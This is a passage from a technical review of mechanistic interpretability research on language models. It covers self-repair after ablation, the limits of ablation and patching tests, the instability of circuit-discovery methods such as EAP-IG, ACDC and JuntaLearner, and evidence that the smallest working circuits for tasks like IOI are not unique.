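Removing a part is hard to interpret when the rest of the network compensates. Suppose that in the three-connection network, B adds its 2 only when A is missing. The intact score is then 2.5, from A and C. If we remove A, B adds its 2 and the score stays at 2.5, so A looks useless even though it supplied most of the score. Removing B alone also changes nothing, because B adds nothing while A is present. Only removing both makes the network fail.

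In the original network, B added 2 both before and after A was removed. Both versions can still perform the task without A, but only the altered one compensates for the loss.

### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking for heads they had missed. Most kinds of head in the IOI circuit come in several copies, so they ablated all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching on the ablated model and took the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the logits as the backup name movers.

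Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the repeated name from its first appearance, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the backups take over. In their setup, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise had limited the drop, they removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' contribution, so other components may have compensated for the freezing. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing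 each group separately.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a larger model on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate this by converting the layer's output into logits on its own, with the normalisation held fixed. The total effect is the change in the same logit when one ablates the layer and lets everything after it recompute. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers by replacing their outputs with those from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would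 expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct effect and may also break later layers.

They then compared every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In the intact model, many late MLP blocks lowered the logit of the top answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. These blocks lowered it less once the ablated layer had stopped promoting that answer. For the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

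The two responses have different implications for uniqueness. Let a component add $x$ to a logit and let a later component add $f$, so that the total is $y = x + f$. Removing the first component leaves $y$ unchanged in either of these cases:

- Erasure: $f = -x$, so $y$ is 0 before and after.
- Takeover: $f$ is 0 while the first component works and equals the missing $x$ once it is gone, so $y$ is $x$ before and after.

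Takeover requires a second mechanism for the task. Erasure doesn't, because the later component was only cancelling the first one.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout causes self-repair. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary, although it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent might occasionally break components during training, which would favor networks that can compensate, but they call this conjecture.

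### Self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define the self-repair of a head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

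Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated, and its prediction improved.

Some of these heads were in the last layer of models that run attention and MLP blocks side by side, so no later component could have responded. The cause was the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains gets magnified:

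$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and the magnification is 2%. Removing the head then changes the logit by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The drop is less than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as only a rough guide. Replacing the head's output with zeros increases this compensation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the remaining signal grew on every token they examined under zero ablation, compared with 91% of tokens when they substituted the head's outputs on other text. They recommend either freezing the normalisation factor or avoiding zero ablation.

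Reduced erasure, often concentrated in a few neurons, explained another part of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, different neurons compensated on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

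Later layers may also routinely oppose earlier ones. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against that of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). When they removed the earlier layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution instead. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this pattern can't explain the backup name movers.

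The backup heads seem able to move names themselves. Rushing and Nanda observed them doing so in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups moved names on IOI sentences too. One explanation is that several heads respond to the same cue and the earliest one removes it. The backups would then be an alternative that the intact model rarely uses on this task, rather than one of two subnetworks that both work in the intact model. Other functions may have no such alternative. Rushing and Nanda's impression was that models don't compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads.

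### Finding a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues prove that examining heads one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with and without the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed.

This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. Holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the ranking's figure to 98%, so rescaling doesn't explain the backups' growth.

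They also checked whether any similar damage would make the same heads compensate. They took 5,000 random groups of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the harm their removal caused. Removing these groups instead gave a figure of 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking agreed only slightly with directly measured repair (average rank agreement of 0.12). In each of eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit for repeated text helped more than adding random heads, but it helped more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

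Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how much a single score can hide. Let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the model's logit difference on prompt $a$ when components $M$ take the values they have on an altered prompt $a'$. The natural indirect effect (NIE) measures what the model loses when only $M$ changes, and the pure indirect effect (PIE) measures what it regains when only $M$ is restored:

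$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

If components didn't interact, a component's PIE and NIE would be equal. For one name mover head in layer 9, the PIE is 2.58 and the NIE is 0.29. Restoring that head alone recovers much of the behaviour, but corrupting it alone does little harm.

In the same experiments, three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they were already contributing. Other backups became more important once the name movers were removed. One head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

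When the name movers were removed, the largest change, greater than any backup head's, came from a negative name mover. Its effect on the logit difference went from -1.25 to +0.27, a change of 1.52. A good part of the compensation in the IOI circuit may therefore come from a head that stops lowering the logit difference.

Interactions also explain why removing the IOI circuit can do more harm than removing the whole model, an effect Shi and colleagues had noticed. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is present, but shift it 1.08 towards the wrong name when the circuit is absent.

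### Pinning the backups

Philosophers who study causation have a standard example of this problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. By the test of removal, her throw made no difference, even though it broke the bottle.

A common solution is to hold part of what actually happened fixed. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we keep it from hitting and then remove Suzy's throw. The bottle now stays intact, so her throw counts as a cause.

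In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They pin some components downstream of $M$, called witnesses $W$, to the values they had in the original run:

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

In the altered three-connection network, removing A ordinarily has an effect of 0, but the effect is 2 when B is held at its original value of 0.

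Researchers rarely know in advance which components will compensate, so the method averages over many choices of $M$ and $W$. This average is called the witness-integrated set effect. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, the ordinary NIE is 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the name movers. The witness-integrated scores are 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers, so the heads that normally perform the task rank above their backups.

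The pinned score describes what a component did in the original run. It doesn't reliably predict what would happen if someone disabled the component in a working model, because the backups would then be free to respond. Pinning also doesn't reveal redundancy between parts that were already active in the original run. In the original three-connection network, B stays at 2 whether or not anyone pins it, and the network still succeeds without A.

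### Searching by removing groups

JuntaLearner, the search method from the same paper, scores groups of attention heads instead of single heads. Each head starts with the same adjustable number, and the search repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to the numbers and select the $k$ heads with the highest totals.
2. Replace those heads' outputs with their values on altered prompts.
3. Pin a chosen share of the later heads, which can be none.
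4. Measure the drop in the logit difference, and use gradients to favour heads whose selection increases it.

The group size $k$ shrinks during the search. For GPT-2 small, the default sizes are 20 heads, then 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large groups can include both a head and its backup, and small groups help distinguish between them. The final ranking comes from the gradients recorded throughout the search.

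Two scores then measure what happens when a circuit is removed. Let $\bar Y_R$ be the average logit difference after replacing the outputs of heads $R$. For a circuit $C$,

$$\mathrm{Kill}(C) = \frac{\bar Y_\varnothing - \bar Y_C}{\bar Y_\varnothing - \bar Y_{\text{all}}}$$

A kill score of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every head. The score can exceed 1, as with the 26-head IOI circuit, where the ablations in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* would give a score of $4.75/3.68$, or about 1.29.

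The net score subtracts the average damage to a set $T$ of other tasks:

$$\mathrm{Net}(C) = \min\{1, \mathrm{Kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T}\max\{0, \mathrm{Kill}_j(C)\}$$

If a circuit's kill score is 0.8 on its own task and 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 on four others, its net score is $0.8 - 0.3/4 = 0.725$. Like the specificity gap, the net score penalises circuits made of parts that every task needs.

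Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The five tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, addition, repeating a list of words, and tracking which object is in which box. Each score below is an average over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits.

| Method | Mean kill | Mean faithfulness | Mean net | Worst net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
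| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching each head alone | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beats patching each head alone. The tuned version does better, but its figures are inflated because they take the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each model and task. The net scores separate the methods more clearly. On Qwen3, EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill in four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative in three. EAP-IG's top heads recurred across tasks, so removing them damaged the other tasks as well.

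The results support removing heads in groups but give only limited support to pinning as a way to find circuits. The default settings for all three models pin nothing. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, while on Qwen3 it raised the net score and lowered the other two. Training on shrinking groups of heads improved every score on every model compared with training on single heads throughout.

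JuntaLearner's practical advantage is speed on large models, because the computation its search needs doesn't depend on the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama, it took about 15 minutes, while patching each head took 97. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than patching.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz's tests of all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons show that a removal can mislead even without self-repair.

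In the first study, on ten questions about capital cities, zeroing the selected neurons cut the answer margin by 27%, but giving them their values from other questions changed almost nothing. Their activations typically differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53. Before the second test, the group had passed every usual check, including a comparison with random neurons. The neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, with no sign of one compensating for another. The same neuron was the strongest for all ten questions, and zeroing the group lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones. Comparison with random neurons is therefore not a sufficient control, because a group can have a larger effect than random neurons without carrying anything specific to the question.

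In the second study, copying in activations from the first step of a two-step riddle flipped the model's preference to that step's answer in 28 of 32 cases. Between one and eight neurons were enough, depending on the riddle, and in 17 of the 28 cases, non-overlapping sets of neurons were each enough on their own.

These neurons were more closely tied to their own riddle than the neurons in the first study were. They shifted its margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, but shifted the margins of other riddles by less than a fifth. But copying in activations from an unrelated riddle also cut the margin by about 85% to 92%, so part of the effect is general disruption.

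The link between disjoint subsets and low confidence is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing the Qwen results. The riddles and models also differ in ways other than confidence. Qwen, where disjoint subsets were rarest, had the largest margins on the riddles that all three models shared.

Disturbing either of these disjoint subsets is enough to spoil the answer, so they are not backups for each other. If they were, removing either one would leave the task intact. If the answers flipped only because information was lost, each subset would be a blocking set, and every subnetwork that solves the riddle would need at least one neuron from each. But the interventions also pushed the model towards the first step's answer, so that conclusion may be too strong.

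### What a removal can establish

If removing a set of parts stops a network from doing a task because the task needs what those parts compute, then every sufficient subnetwork contains at least one of them. This holds for the replacement value and inputs used in the test. Individual parts may still be unnecessary, and there may be more than one sufficient subnetwork. A harmless removal is harder to interpret, because the parts may be useless, duplicated, backed up or already cancelled by something else.

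| Possible misreading | Control |
|---|---|
| Removing any parts of that size would do the same damage | Remove random parts from the same layers |
| The parts supply a constant that the model relies on | Use their values from other inputs of the same task |
| Normalisation hides part of the loss | Freeze the normalisation factor |
| A later component takes over | Freeze later components, or remove them too |
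| An opposing component stops opposing | Track each component's contribution before and after |
| The parts serve every task | Measure the damage to other tasks |

When no activations are frozen, researchers can show that a suspected backup preserves the behaviour only by removing it together with the components it backs up. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the size of the group. Wang and colleagues found the IOI backups by removing three particular heads together, and GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups of three heads.

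## Repeating the search on the same model

Removing parts in groups to look for backups is slow. It is simpler to repeat the search with other examples or settings and compare the subnetworks it finds. If they differ, the model may contain several working subnetworks, the search may be noisy, or the model may handle some examples differently from others. Measuring how much the subnetworks overlap isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

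### A circuit as an estimate from a sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a problem in statistics. Let $S(e,x)$ be the change in the model's score on prompt $x$ when edge $e$ takes its value from a corrupted prompt. The researcher wants the average of this effect over every possible prompt for the task but has only $n$ of them, and so uses the estimate

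$$\hat\mu_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i)$$

and keeps the edges with the highest estimates.

Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges exactly in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they used EAP's approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An average effect can be reliable even if the effect varies between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5%. But applying a cutoff can make the search less reliable than the averages. A search that keeps every edge with an average effect above 1 will almost always keep an edge with a true average of 2. If an edge has a true average of 1.02 and a standard error of 0.05, the search will keep it in about 66% of samples, so two searches will get different results for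 that edge 45% of the time. If many edges lie near the cutoff, small errors in the estimates can produce very different circuits.

### A hundred resampled datasets

To see how much circuits vary in practice, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement. They ran EAP-IG on each and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, and the models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error, as before, is how often the circuit and the full model disagree.

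| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts (bootstrap) | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

New datasets gave more stable circuits than resampled ones, which is odd because the bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples of the same size. The datasets may have differed in size. The low error for paraphrased prompts is also hard to compare with the others, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for the subject–verb task, which had some of the highest errors.

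Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around more than one value. A search that switches between a few distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but so could a few borderline edges.

The high error rates limit what these results can show about uniqueness, because two circuits that fail to reproduce the model aren't rival explanations of it. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, for example, two versions of the method returned circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one edge, but both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts.

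Greater-Than provides a better test because the circuits' errors were lower and nearly equal. One configuration of EAP-IG gave a circuit of 28 edges. Changing the replacement value gave 16 edges, all among the 28. When the researchers also combined scores across prompts by median instead of sum, they got 10 edges, only three of which were among the 28. All three circuits had an error of 19% or 20%.

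Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More data or a better approximation might remove instability but not non-identifiability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also note that counting every edge equally could hide a stable core if the other edges vary between samples.

### How much depends on the method and the unit

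Some of the instability comes from the approximation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared EAP-IG with a method called CEAP on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. CEAP's circuits varied less and were about as faithful.

Some circuits are also much more stable than others. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, three searches with different random seeds and examples found animacy circuits that overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 and had the same faithfulness.

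Agreement between repeated searches also depends on whether the units compared are attention heads or neurons. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how protein language models, which are trained on amino acid sequences, detect repeats. In one model, 180 attention heads appeared in at least one of five circuits from different seeds, and 149 of them appeared in at least four. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in any circuit, only 3,394 appeared in at least four.

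Instability may not matter for every use of a circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Sycophancy circuits from two samples of examples had an edge overlap of only 0.58, but their steering vectors were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Each vector averages over many features, so it hardly depends on which edges the search selected.

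### Different circuits, same copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used a task in which the model has to copy a word. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model should then produce the target. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common.

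They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or, as a control, from a frequency-weighted mixture. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three separately generated datasets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy kept by edges common to all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
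| 160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

The overlaps were well above chance, which is about 0.01 for the largest model. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the model has special circuitry for rare words.

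To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the 1.4B model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band, so these edges were hardly specialised.

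The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. Every model above 70M parameters then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This is good evidence that each of these models uses one method for all the bands, and it doesn't depend on the circuits ACDC found.

### Two kinds of core

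The strict core, made of the edges common to all five conditions, keeps only 14% of the circuit's accuracy in the 1.4B model. A looser core, made of edges found in at least three conditions, recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M.

We would expect this gap if the model has interchangeable routes. Suppose that either of two edges would work at some point in the network, and that every circuit includes at least one of them. One of the two must then appear in at least three of the five circuits, so the looser core always has a working edge at that point. The strict core has neither edge if some circuits include only the first and others only the second. The looser core can therefore work even if the model has real alternatives at many points.

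The alternatives still seem to be variations on a shared design. When the researchers removed any one of the 75 circuits and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 0.44% or less. None of the circuits therefore had a complete backup elsewhere in the model, at least when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts.

The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer words. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which may explain the difference. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. As before, edges specific to one band transferred well, and the looser core recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

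Two other results limit how far the findings extend. In the three largest models, the circuits fell to near-chance accuracy when zeros replaced everything outside them, so they are not sheaves. When limited to as few edges as ACDC's circuits, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. This is another reason not to treat every unstable EAP-IG circuit as a working alternative.

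Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is noisy and that a model's smallest working circuits aren't unique. They leave open whether the model also contains several independent pathways, because testing that would require removing several circuits together.

### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

The evaluation can hide these choices. A source-level test keeps every edge leaving a selected node, so it is easier to pass than an edge-level test, which keeps only the selected edges.

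For the strict core in the 1.4B model, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. A researcher using the source-level test would conclude that the edges common to all conditions do the task almost perfectly, and might report one universal circuit. The edge-level test shows that the task also requires other edges, which vary from one search to the next.

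A source-level test is still reasonable for a claim about which heads or MLP blocks matter, but it can't support a claim about which connections between them matter. In the small XOR network, several wirings of the same neurons tied on every test. Here too, it may be possible to identify the nodes but not the edges.

### A control with two real rules

Transfer tests are informative only if they can fail, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt indicated which rule applied. One rule was to find the earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

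Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads from three of the four layers damaged copying but not memory, while removing the MLP blocks from the same layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same circuit search on these six models.

Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between datasets. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, but this was an easy case because the researchers designed the rules to need different parts and kept only the models where they did. A pretrained model with two competing mechanisms might be harder to diagnose.

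### One circuit, several mechanisms

Averaging over prompts can also make several mechanisms look like one. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao searched for a single circuit on an equal mix of two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. The search used EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

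| Examples used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit combined two mechanisms, which was visible from its edges but not from its scores, since it did well on both tasks. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

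Nobody would mix addition with entity binding by accident, but a single task can contain hidden variety too. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two or three people, and searched for a circuit on each variant. They then tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another, allowing for sampling noise. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

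- In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant.
- In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did.
- In 7 pairs, neither did.

A one-way transfer may just mean that one variant requires everything the other does and more. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the other way round. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, all from IOI and entity binding, are the best evidence for different mechanisms.

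These results are consistent with the copying study because changing how common the words are leaves the rule for copying unchanged, while adding a third person or asking about a different box may change what the model has to do. Overlap doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. Yet in Pythia-1.4B, copying circuits with an overlap of only 0.37 mostly worked on each other's inputs.

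Rai and colleagues propose scoring every edge on each example, clustering examples with similar scores, and running a separate circuit search on each cluster. In all seven pairs with no transfer, the clustering mostly separated the two variants. For four of these pairs, the resulting circuits also clearly specialized by variant. Circuits from random groups specialized in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping, so the method is more useful for suggesting possible mechanisms than for counting them.

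### Prompt families in IOI

The order of the names in an IOI sentence seems to matter in this way. "Mary and John … John … Mary" follows the pattern ABBA, and "John and Mary … John … Mary" follows BABA. The answer is "Mary" in both, but it is the first name in the ABBA sentence and the second in the BABA sentence.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For each attention head, their method, ACC++, splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components along particular directions. It then removes the most important contributions until the head stops attending to its target token. The removed contributions become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads they came from.

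When the researchers clustered the circuits by overlap, the GPT-2 small circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order. The Pythia-160M circuits formed smaller groups that corresponded to the wording of the sentence. This is consistent with *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, which found that different templates activate different circuits.

Both groups in GPT-2 small use the same name mover, head 9 in layer 9, but its inputs differ. In BABA sentences, four earlier heads mark the correct name with a feature that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover matches this feature and copies the name. In ABBA sentences, the correct name comes first, so this can't work, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The two summary signals it receives point in partly opposite directions.

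A list of heads would miss this difference. A search over both name orders could return one faithful circuit that includes the name mover without showing that the head finds its target in two ways. A circuit from one group might also work on the other despite their differences, since Franco and colleagues compared structure and signals but did not test this. Their descriptions of the signals are only suggestive, because a language model both wrote and judged them. Still, if the two groups do reflect different mechanisms, each name order could have its own unique circuit even though IOI as a whole does not.

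### Voting on each component

If a search gives different answers on different data, one remedy is to keep only the parts that recur. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues do this with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each component.
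4. Include a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if the share against it is, and otherwise abstain.

The final circuit omits the components on which the procedure abstains.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces $r$ of the examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all the replaced examples, and the search sees the same data as it would have before. The share of votes for a component can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. If the share was above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 1/2$, which gives

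$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the settings for image classifiers, the guarantee covers one changed example, as well as added and deleted examples. The theorem states that the decision on each component stays the same, but the proof shows only that the component keeps a majority, so a rerun on the changed data could still abstain on it.

Deleting more data can extend the guarantee to many more changes. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts with $p = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which covers 50 changes. But each run keeps only one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would keep none unless the procedure prevents it. With so few prompts per run, the vote favours edges that the search selects from almost any single prompt.

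The resulting circuits were often smaller than ordinary ones and worked at least as well. On IOI, the certified circuit matched the model's perfect accuracy with 13% of the edges, while plain EAP-IG needed 30%. In an image classifier, circuits from 40 repetitions of the procedure had an average overlap of 0.973 across 100 image classes. The repetitions used the same images and search method and differed only in their random deletions. With 1,000 votes per component, the results ought to be close, so the overlap mainly shows that the votes contain little sampling noise.

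A stable result also may not be the only valid one. In the three-connection network, the alphabetical search always returns B, so B would get every vote and the procedure would certify B as part of the circuit and A as outside it. With the reverse search, the procedure would certify A as part of the circuit and B as outside it. Both certifications would be correct, because each describes how one search responds to changes in the data.

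If the search chose its order at random each time, A and B would each get about half the votes. The procedure would then abstain on both and return an empty circuit, even though the network has two working circuits. More repetitions wouldn't help in either case, but a search with a large enough penalty for reusing B would return A.

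## Searching deliberately for a second subnetwork

Chen and colleagues used such a penalty on GPT-2 small. They found a sheaf for a task with DiscoGP, then searched again with an added penalty for every edge they had already used. Repeating an ordinary search can give the same answer simply because the method is biased towards it, so penalising reuse is a better test of whether alternatives exist.

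### The overlap penalty

Let $R$ be the set of edges already selected, $p_e$ the probability that DiscoGP keeps edge $e$, and $n$ the number of edges in the whole graph. The penalty is the expected number of reused edges, divided by $n$:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

Chen and colleagues multiply it by a weight $\lambda_o$ and add it to DiscoGP's usual loss $\mathcal{L}$, which combines fidelity, sparsity and completeness:

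$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda_o P$$

The sparsity term penalizes every edge at the rate $\lambda_s$, and the added term raises this to $\lambda_s + \lambda_o$ for edges in $R$. An edge in $R$ still stays in the new sheaf if removing it would raise the rest of the loss, including the sparsity term, by more than $\lambda_o$.

The completeness term penalizes a sheaf that leaves a working alternative in its complement. If adding edges never did harm, two sheaves with no edges in common could not both be complete, because each would lie inside the other's complement and do the task there. This loss can therefore produce two complete sheaves only if they share important edges, or if other edges in the complement interfere with the task.

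### Two sheaves for IOI

The search produced a sheaf A with 1,158 edges and a sheaf B with 1,289, out of about 32,500. With everything else set to zero, each one picked the right name on every test sentence. They share only 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in either sheaf.

The two sheaves show that perfect accuracy, sparsity and completeness together don't determine a unique, or even nearly unique, set of edges for IOI. This doesn't depend on the existence theorem from the same paper, because both sheaves can be run.

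Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. This pair shares twice as many, far more than chance would explain, even though the penalty discouraged sharing. Chen and colleagues therefore slightly understate the overlap when they describe it as close to chance. The pair also appears to be the most dissimilar they found. In their main series of penalised IOI searches, the first two sheaves share 213 edges, an overlap of 12.9%. Two searches that differed only in their random seeds overlapped by 18.5%.

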